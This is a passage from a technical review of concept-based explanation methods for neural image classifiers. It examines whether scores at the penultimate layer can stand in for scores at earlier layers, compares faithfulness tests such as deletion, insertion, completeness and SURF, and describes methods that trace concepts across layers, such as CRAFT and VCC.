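ResNet-50 on the skin photographs is close to the ideal case. Agreement declines slowly across the five layers, from 1.000 to 0.885, so using the penultimate scores throughout would give an average error of at most 0.115 at any layer.

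On ImageNet, agreement for the same architecture fell from 1.000 to 0.244. An agreement of 0.244 means an average difference of 0.756 between the two layers' scores, and four differences can average that much only if at least three of them exceed 0.5. Two scores that differ by more than 0.5 must lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so for at least three of the four animals, stripes favoured the class at one layer and counted against it at the other. Agreement fell less for SVM vectors, but it still dropped from 0.950 to 0.443.

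The failure of DenseNet-121 on the celebrity photographs is stranger, because the layer nearest to the penultimate one has an agreement of only 0.200 with it, while the next nearest has 0.999. Noise can't explain the low value, because the SignalCAV scores for this network and dataset had an average standard deviation of 0.003. If the average agreement covers all ten pairs of concept and class, 0.200 would fit two pairs that agree completely and eight that reverse completely.

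DenseNet's design may be responsible. Each dense layer adds 32 channels to those it receives and passes all of them on. If Aslam and colleagues recorded only the new channels, the nearest layer's score covers 32 of the 1,024 channels that reach the penultimate layer. The concept's effect through those 32 could easily oppose its effect through all 1,024. In a network like this, a layer's distance from the output doesn't reliably indicate how much its activations overlap with the penultimate layer's.

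### Testing the five-layer rule

Aslam and colleagues say agreement is mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers before the penultimate one. They therefore recommend using the penultimate layer's score in place of the layer's own when the layer of interest is among the final five. The next table shows their results averaged over the twelve combinations of image network and dataset, and the number of combinations above 0.75.

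| Layer, counted back | SignalCAV mean | SignalCAV above 0.75 | SVM mean | SVM above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 11 of 12 | 0.77 | 7 of 12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9 of 12 | 0.77 | 6 of 12 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 11 of 12 | 0.81 | 10 of 12 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 7 of 12 | 0.72 | 6 of 12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 7 of 12 | 0.73 | 6 of 12 |

"Predominantly" is fair for SignalCAV over the nearest three layers. At the fourth, five of the twelve combinations miss the threshold.

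Eight of the successes are also uninformative. In Inception V3 and ResNet-50, only affine steps follow the nearest layer, so difference-of-means vectors computed from the same pictures must give identical scores at that layer and the penultimate one. Six of the eight results are exactly 1.000. The other two, 0.963 and 0.955 on SCDB, suggest that the vectors for the two layers came from different samples of pictures. Without these eight, 30 of the remaining 40 SignalCAV results for the nearest four layers exceed 0.75, so the rule fails by its own standard in a quarter of them.

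The standard is lenient. With four classes and scores of 0 or 1, an agreement of 0.75 means that one class gets the opposite score. Random scores would give an average agreement of 0.5, so 0.75 is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

ImageNet deserves more weight than each of the other three columns because it is the only image dataset with many classes. But Aslam and colleagues tested it with only one concept and four classes, three of them big cats. These results show that the five-layer rule isn't generally valid. They don't establish how often it fails on ImageNet or whether stripes are an unusually difficult concept. Nicolson and colleagues found a similar break with the same concept and architecture, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one experiment.

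Aslam and colleagues recommend SVM vectors for complex settings such as ImageNet because they agreed better there. SVM agreement was higher at four of the five ResNet-50 layers, all but the one nearest the penultimate layer, and it was about 0.77 or higher at four of the five Inception V3 layers. But an analyst can learn which vector agrees better on a new network only by testing the earlier layers, which is the work the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

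### What high agreement can hide

By Theorem 1, every single-run score at the penultimate layer is 0 or 1. If the score is the same in every run, its agreement with an earlier layer that scores $T$ is $T$ or $1-T$. A neutral concept that scores 0.5 at the earlier layer therefore has an agreement of 0.5 either way. A set of concepts of which half agree completely and half reverse also has an average agreement of 0.5, so the measure can't distinguish the two cases.

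Earlier layers can agree perfectly with the penultimate one only if their scores are also saturated at 0 or 1. On the Wikipedia comments, the SignalCAV scores had an average standard deviation of 0.000 and an agreement of 1.000 at every layer, so they must all have been 0 or 1, or too close for the rounded figures to show a difference. This is unsurprising, because "insult" and "obscene" are close in meaning to the class "toxic", and the comparison texts were random tweets. Almost any layer of a competent toxicity detector should respond to that contrast in the same way. Concepts less obviously related to the class would be a harder test of whether the layers agree.

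Two averages can also agree when both are uninformative. If a concept scores 0.5 at both layers because the vectors point in inconsistent directions, the agreement is 1. The measure does not test for significance, and it treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as nearly identical even though they fall on opposite sides of neutral. The consistency score of Nicolson and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it counts 0.55 and 0.99 as full agreement if both are significant and above the null.

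A steadier vector can change the agreement between layers without being more correct, as the normal model of Schnoor and colleagues shows. For simplicity, we assume that all pictures of a class respond alike, and that the mean sensitivity equals its standard deviation at the earlier layer and half its standard deviation at the penultimate one. The table shows how the expected scores change when a different way of computing the vector divides the noise by four without changing the vector's average direction.

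| True effects at the two layers | Noise | Earlier score | Penultimate score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Original | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Same sign | A quarter | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Opposite signs | Original | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Opposite signs | A quarter | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Less noise pushes the agreement towards 1 if the average sensitivities have the same sign, and towards 0 if they don't. SignalCAV's higher agreement in most experiments could therefore come from its lower variance alone. Lower variance could also explain part of its poor results on ImageNet. At the farthest ResNet-50 layer, the SVM agreement of 0.443 is close to what noise alone would produce, while SignalCAV's agreement of 0.244 shows a sign reversal more clearly because it is less noisy.

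At layer4.1, agreement was 0.932 for the SVM and 0.662 for SignalCAV, so the two kinds of vector must have pointed in meaningfully different directions. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means gives an inferior concept vector on ImageNet. They may be right, but agreement between layers doesn't measure which vector represents stripes better.

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) handled saturated scores by breaking ties for the highest TCAV score with the average cosine between the gradient and the CAV. It used logistic regression and 20 runs per concept. Its results also depended on the layer. The ratio it computed from negative controls (comparisons that should show no effect) was 0.65 for the middle layers and 0.90 for the last ones.

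### The necktie check

Aslam and colleagues did look for evidence outside the comparison between layers when they tested neckties and hair colour. Almost none of the blond people in the photographs wear a necktie, so the researchers expected the necktie concept to favour the non-blond class.

SignalCAV fully met this expectation at every layer. SVM vectors scored between 0.87 and 1 at twelve of the fifteen layers, but close to 0.5 at the other three. Aslam and colleagues conclude that both methods found the right concept direction, which is too generous to the SVM. All the vectors had an accuracy above 75 per cent, so accuracy didn't show which would fail.

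Two layers agree whether both give a score of 1 or both give a score of 0. The necktie check can distinguish these cases because the analyst has a reason to expect one answer before looking at any layer. For this concept, the check makes it unlikely that the vector points the wrong way at every layer.

Agreement between layers provides much less evidence that the vector represents neckties. People in neckties tend to be men in suits, so a vector that had captured suits or gender could also score 1 at every layer. The expectation also comes from the data. The 99.35 per cent figure shows that neckties could serve as a shortcut, provided that non-blond people wear them more often, but it doesn't show that the network learned to use that shortcut.

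### Textures that fade and textures that last

A layer can also be a poor substitute because the concept is harder to read from it. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked the accuracy of texture CAVs at the end of each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs of training. They ranked the textures by the area under the accuracy curve, so a texture ranks high if the network learns it early and keeps it readable.

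"Wave" ranked first in the first block, second in the second, and 32nd in the last. "Lined" stayed near the top in all four blocks. An analyst who looked only at the end of this network might get a poor vector for waves and conclude that the network had never learned them.

These ranks measure how readable a texture is compared with others, and they include the early stages of training. They don't show that TCAV scores for waves differ between the blocks of the finished network. Textures also don't always become harder to read towards the output. In the pretrained ResNet-50 that Schmalwasser and colleagues used for their timings, the average FastCAV accuracy was 0.98 at the last layer they probed and 0.89 across all five. So even for one architecture, an analyst can't assume that a particular texture gets harder to read in later layers, or that it stays as easy.

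### Substitution and faithfulness

If other layers in a network give scores close to the penultimate layer's, it is reasonable to use the penultimate layer for similar concepts and classes in that network. The evidence is strongest when the scores aren't all saturated and the steps between the layers aren't affine, because the scores could then have differed.

Layers can agree on an unfaithful answer. The vectors at all layers usually come from the same concept pictures, so a flaw in those pictures affects every layer. If most of the "striped" pictures also show grass, each vector may point partly towards grass, and the scores can agree perfectly on an effect that has little to do with stripes. Researchers can also increase agreement deliberately, as *GCAV* (2025) does by aligning the vectors across layers.

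Disagreement between layers doesn't prove that either score is unfaithful, because two layers can have different scores that are both correct, as in the earlier threshold example. To judge faithfulness, researchers have to compare an explanation with what the network does when they change the concept.

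## Tests of faithfulness by removing concepts and by rebuilding the output

Researchers test faithfulness mainly by removing concepts from the activations and recording how the output changes, or by rebuilding the output from the concepts alone and measuring the error. The original experimental argument for using the penultimate layer relied on removal tests. But these tests are much easier to pass at that layer, so a good score there is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score at an earlier layer.

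### How the removal tests work

Fel and colleagues adapted their deletion, insertion and fidelity tests from research on saliency maps, and the tests work at any layer. To remove a concept, the analyst sets its strength to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts, and runs the head on them to get the new output. As at the penultimate layer, a good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve, and the summed importance of a random set of concepts should match the fall in the output when the analyst removes that set. (For insertion, Fel and colleagues write that they add concepts in "increasing order of importance", which is probably a slip, because a high score would then favour bad rankings.)

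Several importance measures are provably optimal on all three tests at the penultimate layer, where each concept adds its own fixed amount to the logit. Further back, concepts can interact. Suppose concepts A, B and C have strengths of 2, 2 and 0.8, and the rest of the network computes

$$y=\max(0,\;u_A+u_B-3)+u_C$$

The output is 1.8. Removing A or B alone lowers it by 1, and removing C alone lowers it by 0.8. If the analyst deletes A, then B, then C, the output goes from 1.8 to 0.8, stays at 0.8, and then drops to 0. Removing B has no effect once A is gone, so deleting C before B would give a better score.

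The fidelity correlation is even worse, at −1, the lowest possible value. The pair A and B has a summed importance of 2 but lowers the output by only 1, while each of the other two pairs has a summed importance of 1.8 and lowers the output by 1.8. The correlation is this low even though each importance is exactly the effect of removing that concept alone. A low score at an earlier layer may therefore mean that no list of separate importances can describe the head, rather than that the importances were measured badly.

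### The original case for the last layer

According to Fel and colleagues, ACE, ICE and CRAFT were generally applied at a deep layer without quantitative or theoretical justification. To examine this choice, they ran the three tests on the outputs of four successive blocks of a ResNet-50, using ten ImageNet classes and eight ways of measuring importance. On average, all three scores improved towards the end of the network. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the numerical values.

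Fel and colleagues also compared the concepts themselves at the same four blocks. Their measures included reconstruction error and stability, which is high if different subsets of the pictures produce the same concepts. These results favoured the last block too. They therefore recommended non-negative factorisation at the penultimate layer, with Integrated Gradients to measure importance.

This was an advance on choosing a layer by habit, but moving to a later block changes the concepts and also shortens the head, which gives concepts fewer opportunities to interact. At the end of the network, four of the eight importance measures must achieve the best possible score whatever the concepts are. The improvement there shows that separate importances describe a linear map well, but not that the last block's concepts describe the network better than those of an earlier block.

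### FACE adds the network's predictions to the search for concepts

Standard factorisation looks for concepts that reproduce the activations, and a small error in the activations can still change the prediction considerably. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the prediction to the objective. With $A$ for the activations, $U$ for the strengths, $V$ for the concept directions and $h$ for the head followed by softmax, they minimise

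$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;V\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\lVert A-UV^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UV^{\mathsf T})\big)$$

The first term is the usual squared reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the original and rebuilt activations give the same class probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

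Bhusal and colleagues use the penultimate layer to match earlier work and to obtain class-level concepts. They say that earlier layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and deeper ones to meaningful parts of objects. The method can also be used at other layers, since the analyst could replace $h$ with any later part of the network.

They compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ten ImageNet classes, five classes of everyday objects from the COCO dataset, and four attributes of celebrity photographs. Each method used 25 concepts. Their deletion score is the area *above* the accuracy curve, so a higher score is better for both tests in this table.

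| Network | Data | Deletion: ICE | CRAFT | FACE | Insertion: ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| | COCO | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| | Celebrities | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.646 | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
| | COCO | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.764 | 0.974 |
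| | Celebrities | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.649 | 0.858 | 0.960 | 0.978 |

FACE had the highest score in every row. On COCO pictures of trains that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, only 40 per cent kept the right label after CRAFT rebuilt their activations, while FACE preserved the label for every picture in every class. The extra computation is modest. Preparation and optimisation took about 31 seconds on an older graphics card for one ImageNet class with 1,500 images, or roughly nine hours for all 1,000 classes at that rate.

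Whether the KL term produced these gains is less clear. Bhusal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO. When they varied $\lambda$ on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.302 at every setting from $10^{-25}$, which is practically no penalty, up to $10^{-5}$, then rose to 0.420 at $10^{-1}$ and 1.744 at $10^{5}$. An exact minimiser could never have a larger divergence under a heavier penalty, so the optimisation must have failed to reach the minimum at the larger settings. Bhusal and colleagues report that a penalty of $10^{-5}$ clearly improved deletion and insertion, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged divergence. FACE also uses a different optimisation procedure from standard factorisation, which could account for part of its lead.

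The celebrity photographs offer better evidence for the KL term. On ResNet-34, with only four classes to match and $\lambda=10^5$, the divergence was 0.021 with the KL term, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT and 0.212 for ICE.

Bhusal and colleagues also provide a guarantee, which follows from Pinsker's inequality. If $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities before and after rebuilding, then

$$\lVert p-q\rVert_1\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)}$$

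For FACE's average divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet with ResNet-34, the right-hand side is about 0.66, so on average at most half of this, or about 33 per cent, of the probability ends up on the wrong classes. This bound is loose, but the actual shift was also large, with about 27 per cent of the probability on the wrong classes in the runs with a divergence of 0.302.

### Merged concepts can raise a deletion score

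With a linear head, the right order of deletion is easy to find, so differences in deletion score between methods come mostly from the concepts they supply. A method can therefore improve its score by combining more of the evidence for a class into one concept. In the earlier zebra example, two deletions, stripes and then mane, lower the logit from 3.0 to −0.5. If the analyst merges the two concepts into one direction, a single deletion is enough. The deletion score improves even though the explanation is less informative.

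This may have contributed to FACE's results. Its importance scores were the most concentrated in every comparison, with a few concepts accounting for most of the total. Bhusal and colleagues consider this an advantage because short explanations are easier to understand. That is reasonable if each dominant concept is one recognisable thing, but they did not test this with people, and they acknowledge that the KL term could affect how understandable the concepts are.

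For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features. The FACE paper concludes from this that the network relies on facial features. The deletion scores support the claim that FACE's direction matters to the head, but they don't establish that "facial features" is the right name for it.

### What it means to remove a concept

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reject removal tests altogether in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). One of their reasons is that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting the others. Most researchers replace some value with a constant. For example, CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero, and ACE paints the relevant pixels grey.

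The choice of constant can change the ranking even with a linear head. In the zebra example, stripes have a strength of 4 and raise the logit by 0.5 per unit, while the mane has a strength of 1 and raises it by 1.5 per unit. Setting each strength to zero lowers the logit by 2.0 for stripes and 1.5 for the mane, so stripes rank first. If the average picture has a stripe strength of 2 and a mane strength of 0.2, replacing each strength with its average lowers the logit by 1.0 for stripes and 1.2 for the mane, so the mane ranks first. The optimality theorems cover only setting strengths to zero.

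Kumar and Ahuja's other reason is that removing a concept can create activations that no real picture produces. A non-linear network may behave unpredictably on them, so its response reveals little about how it treats real pictures. In earlier work that Kumar and Ahuja cite, researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features by changing its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

Kumar and Ahuja take both arguments from research on feature attribution, the field that produced saliency maps, and include no deletion test in their own experiments. Their closest direct evidence concerns Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), which represents a concept as a subspace with several directions, and a later variant, HU-MCD. HU-MCD's developers had used a deletion test to claim that it was more faithful than MCD. In Kumar and Ahuja's test, this was true only when both methods found few concepts,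 and MCD was more faithful when they found more. The two tests disagree, but this evidence doesn't show which is wrong.

The worry about unrealistic activations is also much weaker at the penultimate layer, because a linear map applies the same rule to all activations and so can't behave erratically on unusual ones. The worry fully applies at earlier layers, where an unusual activation still has to pass through several non-linear steps.

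Unrealistic activations may therefore lower scores near the input, while the simplicity of the head may raise them at the penultimate layer. Both effects would make scores improve towards the output, as they did in the four ResNet-50 blocks, even if the concepts were equally faithful at every layer.

### Rebuilding the output

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to measure how well the explanation predicts the network's output, without changing the activations. This requires a surrogate, a function that turns the concepts in an explanation into a logit for every class. They compare three such tests.

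**Completeness.** The score of Yeh and colleagues uses their trained mapping to rebuild activations for the original head. With $a_{\text{rebuilt}}$ for the accuracy after rebuilding, $a_{\text{orig}}$ for the network's own accuracy and $a_r$ for the accuracy of random guessing, completeness is

$$\eta=\frac{a_{\text{rebuilt}}-a_r}{a_{\text{orig}}-a_r}$$

If the network is 91 per cent accurate, guessing would be 1 per cent accurate and the rebuilt version is 73 per cent accurate, completeness is (0.73 − 0.01)/(0.91 − 0.01) = 0.8. This measures how much useful information the concept scores contain. However, extracting that information may require much of the computation in the trained mapping, which the explanation doesn't show.

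ICE also rebuilds the activations and runs the original head on them, but it rebuilds them from the factorisation and trains nothing extra. Its developers report the relative error in the true class's logit, $|y_t-\hat y_t|/|y_t|$, and the share of images whose top class stays the same.

**SURF.** Kumar and Ahuja's own test, Surrogate Faithfulness, skips the activations and adds up the concepts directly:

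$$\hat y_i=b_i+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,u_{i,k}$$

Here $u_{i,k}$ is the strength of the $k$-th concept for class $i$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance score, and $b_i$ is the network's constant for the class. The formula has the same form as the final linear map, because the logit $w_i\cdot a+b_i$ is a sum of this kind with one concept. That concept's direction is $w_i$ scaled to unit length, and its importance is the length of $w_i$.

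Kumar and Ahuja want a surrogate this simple because it stands for the calculation a reader would have to do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction. They also want it to use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores, which the other two tests ignore. And they measure errors over all $C$ classes, for logits and for probabilities:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}|y_i-\hat y_i|,\qquad \mathrm{EMD}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{C}|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

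Both measures are averaged over the test pictures. The second, a form of earth mover's distance, is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to correct the rebuilt prediction. It ranges from 0 to 1.

### Right about the zebra, wrong about everything else

An explanation can reproduce the predicted class perfectly and still misrepresent the alternatives, as this three-class example shows:

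| Class | Network's logit | Rebuilt logit | Network's probability | Rebuilt probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 5 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Horse | 4 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Tiger | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The rebuilt output matches the original in its top class and in the zebra's logit and probability. The ICE measures give a perfect result, and completeness would be perfect too if every picture looked like this one. But "horse" was a close second in the original output, and the rebuilt output puts "tiger" second instead. Anyone who used the explanation to find out why the network scored zebra above horse would be misled. SURF detects the problem, with a mean logit error of (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2 and an EMD of 0.25.

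Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because each can miss something. If the network's logits are 10, 0 and 0 and the rebuilt ones are 10, −4 and −4, the mean logit error is about 2.7, but the EMD is only about 0.0001 because the zebra has nearly all the probability in both cases. However, adding 3 to every rebuilt logit changes the logit error by up to 3, even though all the probabilities stay the same.

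### The random-concept check

No dataset records how faithful an explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja check the tests on three explanations whose ranking by faithfulness they know in advance. They use a ResNet-50 they trained further on Caltech-101, a dataset of about 100 object categories. The perfect explanation takes its directions and importances from the network's final weights. The second keeps those directions but draws the importances at random, and the third draws both at random. A sound test should give each explanation a worse score than the one before it.

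| Test | Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness surrogate | Top class preserved | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| | EMD | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE surrogate | Top class preserved | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| | EMD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | Top class preserved | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| | EMD | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The ICE surrogate detects random directions but not random importances, because it never uses the importances. The completeness surrogate does much better with random concepts than with perfect ones. When Kumar and Ahuja trained its mapping with a different loss, it no longer did better with random concepts, but it preserved the top class for only about 6 per cent of pictures in all three conditions.

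Part of the completeness result may come from how they adapted the test. According to their description, the mapping has to rebuild all the activations from a single concept score for each class, but Yeh and colleagues designed it to use a whole set of concept scores. The check is a good reason to be cautious about trained surrogates, but it doesn't show that completeness fails in its original setting.

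SURF had an advantage and should be expected to do well, because the perfect explanation consists of the final weights and SURF's formula is the final linear map. The results also show that EMD is nearly the same for good directions with random importances (0.862) as for complete noise (0.883), although the top class survives for 97.5 per cent of images in one case and 1.3 per cent in the other.

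### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven discovery methods with five concepts per class. Besides ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP, MCD and HU-MCD, they included sparse autoencoders and CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition. These are the results for the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, ordered by EMD:

| Method | EMD | Mean logit error | Top class preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
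| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best explanation put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and CRAFT's EMD was almost the same as the fully random explanation's. On a test of the top class alone, five of the seven methods would have scored above 90 per cent.

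Sparse autoencoders also had the lowest EMD on two other image classifiers, VGG11 (0.567) and Inception V3 (0.226), but the order of the remaining methods changed. For example, ICE beat MCD on VGG11 but lost to it on Inception V3. For a MobileNetV2 that predicts attributes of celebrity photographs, MCD had the lowest logit error at 2.83, ahead of the sparse autoencoder at 3.16. Kumar and Ahuja also tested a vision transformer that estimates people's ages. Ages rebuilt from the sparse autoencoder differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. The network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

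Kumar and Ahuja suggest that many methods do badly because they find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class. SURF also applies those concepts to pictures of other classes, for example by rebuilding the tiger logit for a zebra picture from concepts found using only tiger pictures. Sparse autoencoders instead learn one dictionary for all the classes, which here contained 505 concepts, with five active at a time.

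Using more concepts doesn't reliably improve a method's results. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

The ranking also depends on what the importance scores measure. SURF multiplies each concept's strength by its importance, which gives the right logit only if the importance is the change in the logit per unit of strength. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to this quantity, the dot product of the class weights and the concept direction. For ICE they used TCAV scores, and for CRAFT they used Sobol indices, which are shares of variance.

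Neither TCAV scores nor Sobol indices are sensible multipliers. In the zebra example, TCAV gives stripes and mane a score of 1 and grass a score of 0, so SURF would rebuild the logit as 0.1 + 4 + 1 = 5.1. The correct dot products for the same three concepts give exactly the original logit, 3.0. Sobol indices are also unsuitable because doubling every class weight would double each concept's contribution but leave its index unchanged.

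Replacing the importance scores of CRAFT and ICE could therefore remove some of the error measured for them in the benchmark. At this layer, the replacement takes one dot product per concept and class. Kumar and Ahuja tested the explanations as the methods deliver them, which is fair, but their results are stronger evidence against the published importance scores than against the concepts.

### Why the tests rank explanations differently

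The ranking of ICE and CRAFT depends on the test. In the deletion tests by Bhusal and colleagues, CRAFT beat ICE in all six combinations of network and dataset, but in the insertion tests they won three each. In the SURF benchmark, ICE had the lower EMD on all three object classifiers, while CRAFT had the lower logit error on two of them. The two studies used different networks, data and numbers of concepts, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

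*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains why such reversals happen. It studies explanations based on input features, not concepts, and describes each test by three choices: which changes to the input the test compares, which response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. Tests that differ in these choices check different claims, although all are called tests of faithfulness.

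They prove that the conflict can be real with a model of four features whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each of which assigns the features four importance values:

| Importance values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Insufficiency of the top two (lower is better) | Effect of removing the top two (higher is better) |
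|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared error when the values are used to predict the four single-feature effects, so the exact values have the lowest infidelity. The insufficiency column shows how much of the score is lost when only the top two features are kept, and the last column shows how much is lost when those two are removed. Each explanation is best on one criterion. Because the features interact, predicting single-feature effects well, finding a sufficient set of features, and finding a necessary set are three different goals.

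Concept insertion resembles the test of keeping the top features, and concept deletion resembles the test of removing them. With a linear head, these two can't conflict. If a set of concepts contributes $c_S$ to a logit and all the concepts together contribute $c$, then removing the set lowers the logit by $c_S$ and keeping only the set lowers it by $c-c_S$. The set with the largest contribution is best on both tests. When deletion and insertion agree on a logit at the penultimate layer, the second result adds no independent support to the first. (Bhusal and colleagues measured accuracy, which also depends on the other classes' logits, so their two tests could still disagree.)

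SURF can disagree with both even there, because it covers all the classes and depends on the actual size of each importance score. CRAFT's importance scores can rank the concepts for one class usefully but still fail as multipliers for rebuilding the logits of a hundred classes.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers can't settle such disagreements by finding the one correct measure, because requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify what it should claim. They argue that this has to depend on the explanation's intended use. Their main case is the notice that a US lender must send to explain why it refused credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the two interacting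 factors, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice.

ConceptSHAP divides joint effects in the same way, so it can give a low rank to the concept whose removal would change the prediction most. That may be acceptable for dividing credit among concepts, but the ranking is a poor guide for a developer deciding which concept to fix. Similarly, someone who wants to know why a network chose "zebra" over "horse" needs accurate logits for those two classes and may not care about the other 998.

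### What a test at the penultimate layer can't detect

A test that starts from the penultimate activations checks the concepts only against the final linear map. Neither such a test nor the proofs for that layer show how the network computed those activations. The perfect explanation in the random-concept check, for example, has no error, but it consists of the network's final-layer weights and does not explain how the network recognises a zebra. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend combining SURF with a separate assessment of whether people can understand the concepts.

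SURF in its present form doesn't work at earlier layers, because the logits no longer depend linearly on the concepts there. Kumar and Ahuja leave that extension to future work. Deletion and the ICE surrogate work at earlier layers, where they test more of the head, but neither tests the computation before the chosen layer.

Tests that change the picture itself avoid this limit, because the altered picture passes through the whole network. ACE's developers grey out the pixels that belong to a concept, and MCD's developers fill them in with plausible surroundings. The result, however, depends on how realistic the alteration is.

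For the zebra, an analyst could edit the stripes out of the photograph and measure the strength of the "stripes" concept again. If the label is right, the strength should fall from 4 to nearly zero, and the concept's contribution of 2.0 to the logit should disappear too. If the network was responding to the grass behind the animal, the strength would hardly change, even though the explanation had passed every test at the penultimate layer.

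## What methods that follow concepts through several layers reveal

Editing the stripes out of a photograph can show that a concept at the penultimate layer was wrongly named, but finding where in the network the confusion began requires concepts from earlier layers and a way to connect them to later ones. The requirements vary enormously between methods. CRAFT needs only a small extra factorisation, a full concept graph takes 36 hours to compute for a single class, and calculating exact contributions at every layer requires a different kind of network.

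### Splitting a late concept

CRAFT uses recursion because, according to Fel and colleagues, a network's later layers blend concepts that were distinct in earlier ones, and a late concept can end up as an unintelligible mixture. They attribute this blending to the final linear map, which can separate the classes only if pictures of the same class have similar activations by the time they reach it.

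CRAFT treats the class itself as the first such mixture. The analyst collects the pictures that the network assigns to "parachute", including those it assigns wrongly, and factorises the activations of crops from them at a late layer. If one of the resulting concepts makes no sense, the analyst takes the crops that express it most strongly and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. Repeating this step produces a hierarchy of concepts for the class.

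Splitting a concept into sub-concepts takes little computation. Each split uses a tenth of the crops, and the second-to-last stage of ResNet-50 has half as many channels as the last, so each matrix multiplication takes a twentieth as many operations when looking for 25 sub-concepts there. Splitting all 25 concepts would take about a quarter more computation than the original factorisation.

Fel and colleagues recruited 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople to test whether sub-concepts are easier to understand. In one task, participants saw five crops from a class and had to spot the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts were right 70.2 per cent of the time with the original concepts and 74.8 per cent with sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Laypeople's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 67.0 per cent (p = 0.043). In another task, participants saw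 a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and judged the sub-concept the better fit about three quarters of the time.

That preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a narrower group of similar crops will usually seem to fit its members better. A second factorisation at the same late layer might also have produced narrower groups, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the earlier layer. Both tasks also measure what makes sense to people, but a coherent sub-concept could still have little effect on the network's prediction.

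### Linking concepts into a graph

CRAFT finds possible parts of a late concept but doesn't measure how much each part contributes to it. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) add this measurement in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*. They build one graph per class, in which the nodes are concepts at several layers and the edges show how earlier concepts influence later ones.

The procedure has three steps:

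1. Starting at the last layer under study, group the positions in each picture by their activations, which divides the picture into segments. Then divide each segment again using the activations of the layer before, and continue back to the earliest layer.
2. Black out everything except one segment, run the result through the network, and average the activations over the grid. Do this for all the segments and cluster the averages. The cluster centres are the layer's concepts.
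3. Fit a CAV to each earlier concept and measure its effect on each later one.

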